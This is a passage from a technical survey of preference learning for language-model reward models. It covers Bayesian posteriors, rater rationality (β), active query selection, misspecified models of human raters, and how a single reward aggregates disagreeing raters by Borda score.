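where I is the identity matrix and pᵢ is the predicted probability of the choice in comparison i. The approximate posterior is a normal distribution with covariance H⁻¹. A comparison that the reward predicts at 50% contributes 0.25 through the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and one that it predicts at 98% contributes only 0.02, so near-certain choices barely sharpen the posterior. For the email vote, the method gives a gap of 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.55, and a 14.5% probability that bluntness is better. The exact figure is 13.6%.

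A normal distribution is not always a good approximation of the posterior. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) drew Metropolis-Hastings samples from the posterior over rewards for a simulated robot arm that had learned from demonstrations, then fitted a normal distribution to the samples. A robot that started its questioning from the fitted distribution did worse than one that used the original posterior.

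Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. The modeller picks a convenient family of distributions q and adjusts its parameters to maximise

E_q[log likelihood] − KL(q ‖ prior),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q has moved from the prior. The maximum is the member of the family closest to the true posterior, again in terms of KL divergence. The result can have only the shapes that the family allows, and a simple family often understates the uncertainty. The advantage is speed. Wang and colleagues need less than a second per posterior, which lets them look several questions ahead and recompute the posterior for many hypothetical answers.

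A cruder method is to train an ensemble of reward models that differ in their random starting points or data, and treat the spread of their scores as uncertainty. This gives developers a handful of plausible rewards but not the probability of each. Language models are usually trained with a single reward model, which provides no such measure of uncertainty.

### Bayesian reward models for language models

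Most attempts to compute a posterior for a language-model reward cover only a small part of the network. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies the Laplace approximation to LoRA weights, a small set of parameters that developers add to a model to fine-tune it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same approximation for the final layer alone. It uses the posterior to calculate the probability that an answer's advantage (its reward relative to other answers to the same prompt) has the wrong sign. If the estimated advantage is A and its posterior standard deviation is s, this probability is Φ(−|A|/s), or 16% when |A| = s. The paper also shows that replacing each advantage with its posterior mean gives the ordinary training update, so the posterior changes that update only if developers also use its spread.

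The largest gains come from Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. Their model, BNRM, describes each answer by a set of non-negative factors, most of them near zero, and multiplies them by non-negative weights that all answers share. Variational inference fits distributions to both the factors and the weights, and the choices still follow the Boltzmann model. These are the accuracies after training a 2-billion-parameter model, Gemma 2B, on 40,000 comparisons:

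| Test set | Plain Boltzmann fit | Ensemble | BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback (held-out data) | 68.8% | 69.9% | 74.2% |
| HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 72.2% | 83.6% |
| MT-Bench | 69.1% | 71.1% | 75.2% |
| RewardBench | 64.5% | 65.2% | 72.5% |

On pairs of answers chosen so that the worse one is longer and better formatted, BNRM reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.49 to 0.12. It's not clear how much of this is due to the posterior, because BNRM also forces most factors towards zero. InfoRM, another method, which filters irrelevant information out of the network's features, did slightly better than BNRM on HHH-Alignment (83.9%).

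The effect on chatbots trained with the reward is less convincing. Duan and colleagues report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 percentage points for two chatbots on eight benchmarks, but the scores they list give smaller average gains. One chatbot's average rises from 67.5% to 75.0%, with two thirds of the gain coming from a single trivia test, and the other's rises from 62.1% to 62.3%.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) puts the distribution on the choice probability instead of the reward. Its model, ICRM, reads example comparisons and returns a Beta distribution over the probability that answer A beats answer B. The mean of the distribution is the Boltzmann probability σ(Δ), and a separate output sets how narrow it is. Accuracy on the benchmark RM-Bench rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary Boltzmann reward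 model scored 70.2%, about the same as ICRM with 64 examples, so the benefit of ICRM is that users can redirect it with examples.

Hong and colleagues also reversed the preference labels on anywhere from none to all of the examples and tested the model on moral dilemmas. The share of dilemmas on which it followed the reversed preference stayed close to the share of reversed examples, with an average error of 0.10 for 8 examples and 0.08 for 64. If 30% of the examples reflected a minority preference, the model would thus follow that preference on roughly 30% of the dilemmas, at least when researchers create the minority by reversing labels. In an ablation on another dataset, removing the KL term that pulls the distribution towards the prior left ICRM no better calibrated than a Boltzmann model given the same examples.

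However, the width of ICRM's curve depends on λ, the weight that the developers put on the KL term. Hong and colleagues prove that the best-fitting concentration is 2 + 1/λ with a uniform prior. With λ = 0.1, the curve is as narrow as it would be after ten votes on a pair, even if nobody voted on it.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) chooses which pairs to label using an epistemic neural network, a single network that represents a distribution over reward functions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead gives each answer a distribution of quality scores, and reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. That distribution can have two peaks when raters disagree, but it describes how much the scores vary rather than how unsure the learner is about the reward, so it isn't a posterior.

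### Inferring β along with the reward

All these calculations take β as given. β can be inferred along with the reward if the reward's scale is fixed, since only the product of β and that scale can be inferred from choices alone. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, fix the scale by requiring the reward weights to be non-negative and sum to one. They start from a library of language models, each trained for one reward, such as the clarity of a story. A user compares pairs of outputs, and the method infers how much weight the user gives each reward, then blends the models in those proportions.

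The probability of choosing A is σ(β w·d), where d holds the differences in the rewards. (Shen and colleagues write the formula with a temperature, which is 1/β.) The choices determine the products bₜ = βwₜ. Because the weights sum to one,

β = b₁ + b₂ + …, and wₜ = bₜ/β.

If the choices imply b = (3, 1), then β is 4 and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A careless user with the same tastes might produce b = (0.6, 0.2), which gives the same weights with β = 0.8. We can recover β and the weights this way only if the comparisons vary in every direction, because if two rewards always rise and fall together, no number of choices can show which one the user cares about.

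Shen and colleagues place a prior on the weights that treats all rewards alike and another on the temperature. They sample the weights and temperature together with the No-U-Turn Sampler, an MCMC method that uses the slope of the posterior to take longer steps. Before fitting, they rescale every comparison so that its largest difference on any reward is 1. The predicted error rate is then the same for a pair of stories that differ slightly and a pair that differ greatly in the same proportions. As a result, β measures how consistently a user makes trade-offs, and the model no longer includes the Boltzmann assumption that errors become rarer as the stakes rise.

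The constraint also prevents the model from representing unusual users who dislike a quality that the library counts as good, because their preference requires a negative weight. Suppose the rewards are detail and fluency, and a user consistently picks the less detailed output regardless of fluency. The closest fit gives detail no weight and sets β near zero, so the user looks like someone who answers at random, despite having a firm and simple preference.

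In the tests, language models simulated users with different tastes. After 100 comparisons, the blended models beat an equal blend in 92% of decided contests for radiology summaries, 77% for image captions and 64% for stories. However, a blend based on the maximum-likelihood weights beat one based on the posterior mean in 72%, 55% and 57% of contests, respectively. The posterior mean varied less between samples of choices, probably because the prior pulls it towards equal weights, which also makes it understate strong tastes.

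In simulations that matched its assumptions, the method's 90% intervals contained the true values 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. Intervals from the prior alone did about as well and were about as wide, so this coverage does not show that the method learned much from the comparisons. Ten comparisons can inform at most ten of the 28 independent directions in which the 29 weights for radiology summaries can vary.

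### Choosing what to ask, and whom

A posterior also shows which questions are worth asking. Merker and colleagues choose the pair with the greatest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the part that would remain even if the reward were known:

gain = H(average p) − average H(p).

Here p is the probability of choosing A under one candidate reward, the averages are over the posterior, and H is the entropy in bits. A question is useful when plausible rewards give confident but conflicting predictions. If every plausible reward gives p = 0.5, the answer is uncertain but provides no information about which reward is correct.

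*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes two simpler rules for choosing pairs. Uncertainty sampling picks the pairs whose outcomes are most uncertain under the reward model. The other rule, based on Fisher information, picks a set of pairs that maximises the determinant of Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ, the same sum that determines the width of the Laplace approximation.

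Barnett and colleagues apply this reasoning to people. Given a pair of options and several raters with known β values, they query the rater whose answer they expect to make the posterior most accurate, measured by squared error or log loss. The log-loss version is equivalent to maximising information gain. They find that a less rational rater is often more informative.

Two small cases show why. In each, two candidate rewards are equally probable. In one case they disagree about which option is better, with gaps of +1 and −1. In the other they agree that A is better but disagree about how much, with gaps of +1 and +3. The table gives the information from one answer:

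| Rater's β | Gap is +1 or −1 | Gap is +1 or +3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 1 | 0.16 bits | 0.07 bits |
| 4 | 0.87 bits | 0.01 bits |

The careful rater's choices are by far the best evidence of which option is better. Once A is known to be better, they are almost no help in determining whether the gap is 1 or 3, because the careful rater picks A almost every time in both cases. A rater with β = 1 picks B 27% of the time if the gap is 1 and 5% of the time if it is 3, so the size of the gap can be inferred from how often this rater picks B.

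Barnett and colleagues tested the idea on simulated restaurant choices. They used 21 raters, with β values from 0 to 4, and three weights, for cleanliness, vegan options and spiciness. Over 100 questions, averaged across 100 runs, choosing the rater this way gave smaller errors than always asking the most rational rater, asking a random one or asking one with β = 1. The best β was high at first and fell as the posterior narrowed. They also prove that the posterior converges to the true reward if every β is positive and finite.

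These results assume that the β values are known and that everyone shares one reward. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) relaxes the first assumption by estimating each rater's β, and also takes into account that some raters cost more to ask. Barnett and colleagues leave differences in taste to future work. The assumption of a shared reward matters here because the method learns from mistakes and would count a sincere preference for B as a mistake.

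Merker and colleagues found some evidence that better-chosen questions help in a study with 12 people, who each answered ten questions per task about how a robot arm should carry a mug. The robot recovered the intended reward significantly better when its prior was wide for the features that earlier demonstrations had neglected, and better still when it also told participants which feature it was unsure about. But the researchers gave everyone the same four objectives, so the study does not show how well actively chosen questions work when people want different things.

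The benefit of active selection is less certain for language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active selection with random pairs on the same labelling budget and finds random selection competitive. Poor uncertainty estimates may be part of the reason. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods for producing these estimates and concludes that most earlier work would have benefited from starting with a model already tuned for reward modelling.

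### A lasting split in a pooled posterior

Suppose 70% of raters always choose A, 30% always choose B, and a developer fits one gap to all of them with β = 1. More data won't make this model correct, because it assumes every choice is a noisy reading of the same gap. Shen and colleagues prove that in such cases, under mild conditions, the posterior concentrates on the reward that minimises the expected log loss, even if no reward in the model is true. Here that is a gap of 0.85, the same as the maximum-likelihood fit to the email vote.

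With a flat prior, the posterior's standard deviation after n labels is about 1/√(0.21n), where 0.21 is 0.7 × 0.3. That is 0.69 after ten labels and 0.07 after 1,000, when a 95% interval runs from 0.71 to 0.98. This interval describes the overall vote and may not be near any individual rater's reward gap. If each rater always chooses the same option, the gaps under the Boltzmann model are large, positive for one group and negative for the other.

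For a linear reward, the log of the Boltzmann likelihood is concave, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere. With a normal prior, the posterior therefore has a single peak, however sharply the raters disagree. A better algorithm, such as MCMC, would sample this peak accurately but would not find a second one for the minority. The posterior can show two groups only if the model represents them, for example with a separate reward for each.

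Choosing questions by information gain won't lead the developer to look for the minority either. After 1,000 labels, another answer about this pair provides about 0.0007 bits, so the rule selects other questions. Uncertainty sampling may keep selecting the pair, because a 70% prediction is still uncertain, but each new label only narrows the posterior around 0.85.

### Small groups in a hierarchical model

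A hierarchical model does have a place for groups. It gives each one its own reward and assumes that these rewards are themselves spread around an overall mean. The groups then share information, which helps those with little data but also pulls them towards the mean. If the groups' gaps have a variance of 1 and each label measures a group's gap with a variance of 40, the estimate gives the group's own data a weight of

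1 / (1 + 40/n) = n / (n + 40),

and the overall mean gets the rest. A group with 20 labels has a weight of 0.33 on its own data, and one with 200 labels has a weight of 0.83.

This can reverse a group's estimated preference. Suppose the overall mean favours A by 1 and the group's own labels favour B by 1. With 20 labels, the estimate for the group is 0.33 × (−1) + 0.67 × 1 = 0.33 in favour of A. It favours B only with more than 40 labels, and with 200 it favours B by 0.67.

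The strength of the pull toward the average depends on how rational the raters are assumed to be. When the reward gap is near zero, one Boltzmann choice measures it with a variance of about 4/β², so a variance of 40 corresponds to β = 0.32. With β = 1, the variance is 4, and the same 20 labels get a weight of 0.83 instead of 0.33. If a developer underestimates how reliable a small group's raters are, the model gives their labels less weight and the average of everyone else more.

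If the groups really are spread as the model assumes, shrinkage gives the smallest average squared error. But the errors fall mostly on small groups far from the mean, which the average doesn't show. Keeping the full posterior limits the damage. For the group with 20 labels, the posterior has a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.82, which leaves a 34% probability that the group prefers B. A developer who sees that figure has a reason to collect more labels from the group, whereas the point estimate indicates only that the group prefers A.

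## How far off is the reward when the model of a rater is wrong?

Reward inference can go wrong even with a single rater whose preferences never change. Suppose the rater considers reply A better than reply B by 1. Reply B is longer, which sways the rater toward it by 1.5, although the rater would say on reflection that length does not make a reply better. With β = 1, the rater picks A with probability σ(1 − 1.5) ≈ 38% instead of σ(1) ≈ 73%. A developer who fits the ordinary Boltzmann model infers that B is better by 0.5.

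### Random and systematic error

Random errors are independent of one another and do not favour any kind of option, so they average out as the data grow. The rater's bias towards length is a systematic error, because it always pushes towards the longer reply. With or without this bias, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.2 after 100 such comparisons and 0.02 after 10,000. But the estimate settles at 1 without the bias and at −0.5 with it, so more data makes the biased estimate look more certain without correcting it.

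Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same distinction to working conditions. Stress that affects raters independently and in no consistent direction acts like extra noise, but if it consistently shifts judgments in one direction, averaging doesn't remove the shift and it enters the reward. They offer this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it.

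Random errors can still distort a reward if the model leaves them out. Suppose a faulty form reverses 10% of a rater's choices and the developer doesn't allow for this. With β = 1, true gaps of 1 and 4 are estimated as 0.78 and 2.05. The order is right, but the larger gap is now 2.6 times the smaller one instead of four times, so a chatbot would trade one quality against another at the wrong rate. More data reduces sampling error but doesn't correct this distortion. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found the same scaling trend with clean labels as with noisy labels, where 33.6% were wrong, and suggests that noisy labels need more samples before the trend emerges clearly.

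The effect also depends on which choices are wrong. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF with some of the labels reversed. Reversing 16% of the labels at random halved the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers for a model with 86 million parameters. For a model with 2 billion parameters, halving the gap took 33%. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps removed nearly all of the signal in both models, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact.

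Raters may not notice such errors in their own records. In the same study, 50 people chose between answers and then explained their choices. On some trials, the page showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice the switch in 91% of 200 cases, and some praised the answer they had rejected.

Systematic errors can do less harm than random ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains reward models on graded ratings, found that a systematic shift in the ratings made almost no difference, while replacing half the labels with random ones lowered accuracy moderately. A uniform shift may leave the comparison between two options unchanged, whereas the length bias is harmful because it favours one option over the other.

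### How a tiny modelling error can ruin the inference

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly correct model of a person always leads to a nearly correct reward. They studied demonstrations, such as steering a spacecraft, rather than choices between pairs, and estimated the reward's unknown parameters θ by maximum likelihood. They measured the modelling error as the KL divergence between the person's true action probabilities and the assumed ones, and the reward error as the squared distance between the true θ and the inferred θ.

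Their first result is that if actions can vary continuously, then for any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, a person could behave almost exactly as the model assumes and still have a θ far from the inferred one.

The proof constructs this person from the data. Draw a tiny window around each observed action, and pick a value of θ far from the inferred one. If θ has that value, the person strongly favours actions inside the windows. Otherwise the person behaves as the model assumes. The windows cover so little of the range of possible actions that the divergence is negligible, and narrowing them makes it smaller still. Yet every observed action lies inside a window, so anyone who knew how this person really behaves would infer the distant value. (The theorem puts the squared error above half of the largest squared distance between candidate values. That cannot hold if the inferred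 value is in the middle of the range, but the construction still allows an error of half the range.)

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirks would have to coincide with exactly the actions in the dataset. Such windows cannot occur in pairwise choices, which have only two options.

In pairwise inference, small errors in probabilities close to 0 or 1 can cause large errors in other predictions. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider three options, where A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model, these two figures determine how often A beats B. If the trained model puts the first figure at 98.01%, it predicts that A beats B 50% of the time. If it puts the figure at 99.99%, it predicts 99.5%. (The paper prints 96%, but its formula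 gives 99.5%.) The predictions differ this much because the reward gap between A and C is 3.9 in the first case and 9.2 in the second.

### When the error stays in proportion

The second result of Hong and colleagues is a guarantee, and it needs two assumptions. One is that a single θ fits the data best. The other is strong log-concavity, which means that the log-likelihood, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount c. Then, on average over datasets,

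‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL(person ‖ model),

where the divergence is an average over the situations that the person meets. The bound is linear in the squared error, so cutting the divergence to a quarter halves the distance that the bound allows.

The proof is easiest to see with unlimited data, where the inferred θ maximizes the assumed model's average log-likelihood. Because of the curvature, this maximum exceeds the value at the true θ by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them. The person's own action probabilities give the highest average log-likelihood any model can reach, which exceeds the assumed model's value at the true θ by exactly the KL divergence. So c/2 times the squared distance is at most the KL divergence.

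The same reasoning applies to a reward gap inferred from pairwise choices. Suppose β = 1, the candidate gaps run from −1 to 1, and a mild length bias makes a true gap of 1 look like 0.5. The squared error is 0.25 and the bound is 0.28. If the candidates run from −4 to 4, the bound rises to 3.2, because the Boltzmann likelihood is nearly flat at large gaps, which makes c small. The bound is therefore much less useful when large gaps are possible.

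Strong log-concavity can also fail entirely. Hong and colleagues describe a small navigation problem where, as a reward increases, a move becomes attractive, then unattractive, then attractive again.

They tested the guarantee in simulation first. In three grid worlds, a simulated person headed past lava and a smaller reward toward a goal of unknown value. Some underestimated the 30% chance of slipping, and others undervalued the future. In the game Lunar Lander, where the unknown was the position of the landing pad, simulated pilots misjudged their thrusters or had not finished learning to fly. In every case, the reward error grew at most in proportion to the divergence.

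To test real behaviour, the researchers recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a model to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. The inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the imitation, which is evidence that better models of people help. But a single model imitated all 10 players, and every test, simulated or human, involved inferring only one unknown number.

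Later work by Skalse and Abate (2024), *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, is less reassuring. They object to measuring reward error by squared distance, because multiplying every reward by 100 moves it a long way without changing which behaviour is better, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but rank behaviours in opposite orders. They instead compare how two rewards rank possible courses of action. By this measure, no continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a small reward error when the person deviates slightly from it. A wrong β leaves the ranking unchanged, but even the slightest mistake about how much the person discounts the future can lead to a reward that is almost unrelated to the true one.

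The two papers are compatible because Skalse and Abate consider the worst case across almost any reward function, while Hong and colleagues exclude the most ambiguous problems by assumption. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate rewards might restore some guarantees, as long as the true reward is still among them.

Stronger assumptions about the person can help too. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning a task. Assuming only that they do nearly as well as the best strategy in the long run is enough to infer their preferred action in each situation, but not to draw general conclusions about the rest of the reward. Assumptions closer to the Boltzmann model allow a bound on the error in the whole reward.

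### Irrational behaviour can reveal more

An earlier study separated the cost of a person's irrationality from the cost of modelling it wrongly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, start from the Bellman equation, which describes a perfect planner:

V(s) = max over actions of E[r + γV(s′)].

The value V of a situation s is the expected reward r from the best action plus the value of the next situation s′, discounted by a factor γ. Changing parts of this equation produces different kinds of irrationality. Adding noise to the choice of the best action gives Boltzmann behaviour, distorting the probabilities gives optimism, distorting the rewards gives loss aversion, and lowering γ gives shortsightedness.

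One study simulated eight kinds of irrational people in 20 random decision problems and computed the exact posterior over 64 candidate rewards. When the inference used the correct model, seven of the eight kinds, at some level of severity, revealed more about the reward than a perfectly rational person did. The exception was the kind that included loss aversion.

Rational people's behaviour can reveal little about the reward because they may act the same way whatever it is. Occasional mistakes can make behaviour more informative, as Barnett and colleagues found with pairwise choices. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, but the exact choice probabilities of a Boltzmann chooser identify it completely.

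The same effect appeared in a simulation of drivers who had to merge into traffic. The task was to infer which of four rewards a driver had, and the rewards differed in the weight they gave to speed.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss (lower is better) | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

A log loss of 1.386 corresponds to guessing at random among the four rewards. The drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly whatever their reward. The shortsighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed their preferences.

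This advantage depends on using the correct model. When Chan and colleagues treated all the simulated people as Boltzmann choosers, the inference was sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. The harm from using the wrong model was much greater than the differences between kinds of irrationality.

In a small example, a nearby reward is worth 1 and a distant one is worth either 0 or 4, with equal prior probability. The true value is 4, but a shortsighted person never considers the distant reward and takes the nearby one. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, this choice is evidence that the distant reward is worthless, and the probability of the true value falls from 50% to 6%. After a second such choice, it falls to 0.4%. A model that included the shortsightedness would have kept the probability at 50%.

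In many cases, a model that assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong severity still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. These results all come from simulations in which each person had one known irrationality, though the regret model's better predictions of real choices are consistent with them.

### Fitting β to the person

Developers rarely know in what way a rater is irrational. A simpler remedy is to keep the Boltzmann model and estimate β instead of setting it to 1. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) add a calibration stage, in which they tell a person which reward to pursue and estimate β from the person's behaviour. They then use that β to infer a different reward that they treat as unknown.

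In the simulations, people moved around a grid of coloured squares, and each of the four colours had its own reward. When these people were very noisy, the fitted β did much better than β = 1 and about as well as the true β. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. With β = 10, for example, the model assigns a probability of only 0.005% to a mistake at a gap of 1, so a single mistake can nearly rule out the true reward.

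This result is compatible with the proof that a wrong β leaves the ranking intact, because the proof assumes unlimited data from a true Boltzmann chooser and allows a reward of any size. Ghosal and colleagues used five pieces of feedback at a time and fixed the overall size of the reward, and β matters under those conditions.

Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases. One simulation combined shortsightedness with a tendency to focus on the most intense moment. The researchers measured the loss from acting on the inferred reward, on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (no better than acting at random). The loss was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of both biases, although the last two are within each other's margin of error. For pairwise comparisons, the researchers tested only shortsightedness, and fitting β substantially improved the inference when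 the bias was not too strong.

Adjusting β did not help with optimism. The best β varied with the reward, and at some levels of optimism no Boltzmann model came close to the behaviour for any reward. With extreme shortsightedness, the Boltzmann model matched the behaviour well, but about equally well for many different rewards, so a close fit did little to show which reward was correct.

No β can capture the bias of the rater who likes long replies, because β only rescales the gaps and can't subtract the 1.5 that length adds. When the worse reply is longer, this rater picks the better one 38% of the time. Any positive β predicts more than 50%, so the best value is β = 0, which discards the choices. If the better reply is instead the longer one in half of the calibration pairs, the rater picks the better reply 65% of the time overall, which gives β = 0.62. The inferred gap is then 4.0 when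 the better reply is longer and −0.8 when it is shorter, although both should be 1.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. Fitting β improved inference from the demonstrations, which were difficult to give because the controls were slippery. It made little difference for comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. The researchers could calibrate β because they had told everyone what to value, but a developer who asks for people's own opinions has no known reward to calibrate against.

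### Lowering β for choices that look biased

A single β for each person gives that person's careful and careless judgments the same weight. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every comparison its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

β = σ(k(t − D)),

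where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, for example, β is 0.98 when D = 0.1 and 0.02 when D = 0.9. The judge assesses the chosen answer and not just the question, so a sound answer to a misleading question keeps its weight.

They used two collections of questions that are designed to provoke biases. BRU has 205 questions on eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy, and CogBias has about 30,000 questions on 30 biases. The researchers turned each question into a choice between a correct (or least biased) answer and a biased one. No people made these choices. The researchers assigned the labels themselves, normally with three labels for the biased answer to every one for the correct answer. They trained a reward model on the labels and used it to fine-tune a language model. These are the shares of correct answers on CogBias:

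| Biased labels per correct label | β = 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The language model scored 42.4% before any fine-tuning. On BRU, with three biased labels for every unbiased one, the method reached 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% for fixed values of β. But BRU had only 21 test questions, and the gain of 8.3 percentage points over the original model was not statistically significant.

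Other fixed values of β did no better than 1 because three biased labels outweigh one correct label whenever they all share the same β. When the fitted gap is zero, each label's influence on the fit is proportional to its β, so the correct label can outweigh the biased ones only if its β is more than three times theirs.

The method therefore depends on the judge's accuracy. The share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four where it was little better than chance. On CogBias, the researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge was consistently wrong, and reversed its verdicts there. They chose k and t by testing them on questions with known answers.

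Suppose instead that the question has no known answer, such as whether to close a failing family shop. One reply recommends closing it, and the other recommends keeping it open because three generations have worked there. A judge might attribute a preference for the second reply to the sunk cost fallacy, one of the biases in BRU. Some raters may be making that mistake, but others may care more about family continuity than about income. If the judge sets D at 0.9 for both groups, their choices get about a fiftieth of the weight of a choice with D = 0.1. Accuracy on a validation set could not reveal the judge's error, because nobody can say which reply is correct.

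Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism. They say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have found people to be less rational. That is a reasonable defence for probability puzzles, but they did not test whether a judge would keep to such cases in ordinary preference data. They also excluded the stereotyping questions in CogBias because, they said, these concern social rather than cognitive bias.

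In the three-to-one tests, the judge let a quarter of the labels prevail over the other three quarters. The same mechanism could help a minority if the judge treats the majority's view as a bias, or silence a minority if the judge mistakes its unfamiliar view for a bias. The experiments do not measure how often either would happen.

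## What does a single reward learn from raters who disagree?

A reward pooled across raters can be wrong even when the rationality model describes each rater correctly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a mixture of Boltzmann raters with different rewards does not in general behave like any single Boltzmann rater. The fit still returns one number per option, so it has to combine the raters' rewards, usually in a way the developer did not choose.

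### Ranking by Borda score

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Boltzmann fit ranks options by their Borda score. An option's Borda score is the average probability that a rater prefers that option to another. The theorem assumes that developers sample pairs of options uniformly, that the reward can give every option its own number, and that there are enough choices to determine the true split among raters on each pair.

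The proof takes a few lines. Write p(a, c) for the share of raters who choose a over c. The logistic loss is smallest where its slope with respect to each reward is zero, which for option a means

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c),

with both sums over every other option c. The fit therefore matches each option's predicted wins to its actual wins, the same condition as in the old entropy argument for the Boltzmann formula. Now add one half to each side, for a comparison of a with itself. The left side becomes f(r(a)), where

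f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(c)), summed over all the options, including a.

Every option has the same f, and f rises with t, so an option with more wins has a higher reward. An option's Borda score is its wins divided by the number of other options, so the rewards rank options by Borda score. A penalty on squared rewards adds another term that rises with t, so the result still holds. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation back to Zermelo and the ranking result to a 2009 paper on voting.

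If developers sample some options more often than others, each opponent counts in proportion to how often it appears. If the reward has to be a weighted sum of fixed features, the theorem no longer applies, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that the fit can then rank an answer below another even though every rater prefers it. This can happen because the same few weights have to fit all the comparisons, so the best overall fit may get a unanimous comparison wrong in order to improve many others. A large language model is much more flexible than a weighted sum, but it doesn't give every answer an independent reward either, so the Borda ranking is an idealisation.

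For raters who never make errors, the Borda score depends only on where each rater ranks an option, not on how much the rater likes it. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 30% of raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 10% of raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda score | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

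Option a has by far the highest average utility, and 60% of raters prefer it to every other option. But the fitted reward is highest for option b, because 40% of raters rank a last and nobody ranks b last.

One simulation used options numbered from 0 to 1. For options below 0.8, every rater's utility equaled the option's number. For options above 0.8, half the raters had a utility of twice the number and the rest had zero, so the average utility still equaled the number. Option 0.9 therefore has a higher average utility than option 0.7, but its Borda score is only 0.5, compared with 0.8 for option 0.7. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda scores, not the average utilities.

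The two rankings match when the differences between raters look like independent noise with the same distribution for every option. They can differ when raters agree about most options but disagree sharply about a few.

Disagreement can also come from the instructions given to raters. The same researchers trained reward models on HH-RLHF, with half the labels marking the more helpful reply and half the less harmful one. GPT-3.5 supplied many of the labels so that the prompt wouldn't reveal which standard applied. They then compared a safe and a harmful reply to each of 187 prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The harmful reply scored higher in 52% of cases when the model was trained on helpfulness alone, 4% when trained on harmlessness alone and 25% when trained on both. Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a spread of scores instead of one number.

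### Consistent raters hide how much they care

In the college-admissions example, let A be an answer that leaves out information about the Pell Grant and B an answer that includes it. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A by 0.1, because the information is a slight nuisance, and 20% prefer B by 0.9, because they need the money. B's average utility is then higher by 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.10.

With only two options, an option's Borda score is its share of the choices. The share for A is

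0.8 σ(0.1β) + 0.2 σ(−0.9β),

where β is the raters' own rationality parameter. The developer fits the gap with an assumed β of 1 throughout:

| Raters' β | Share choosing A | Fitted gap in favour of A | Effect of one minority rater, relative to one majority rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.478 | −0.09 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.00 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.585 | 0.34 | 2.2 |
| No errors | 0.800 | 1.39 | 1.0 |

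The fit correctly ranks B above A when β = 1, but it ranks A well above B when raters make no errors, even though their values are the same in both cases.

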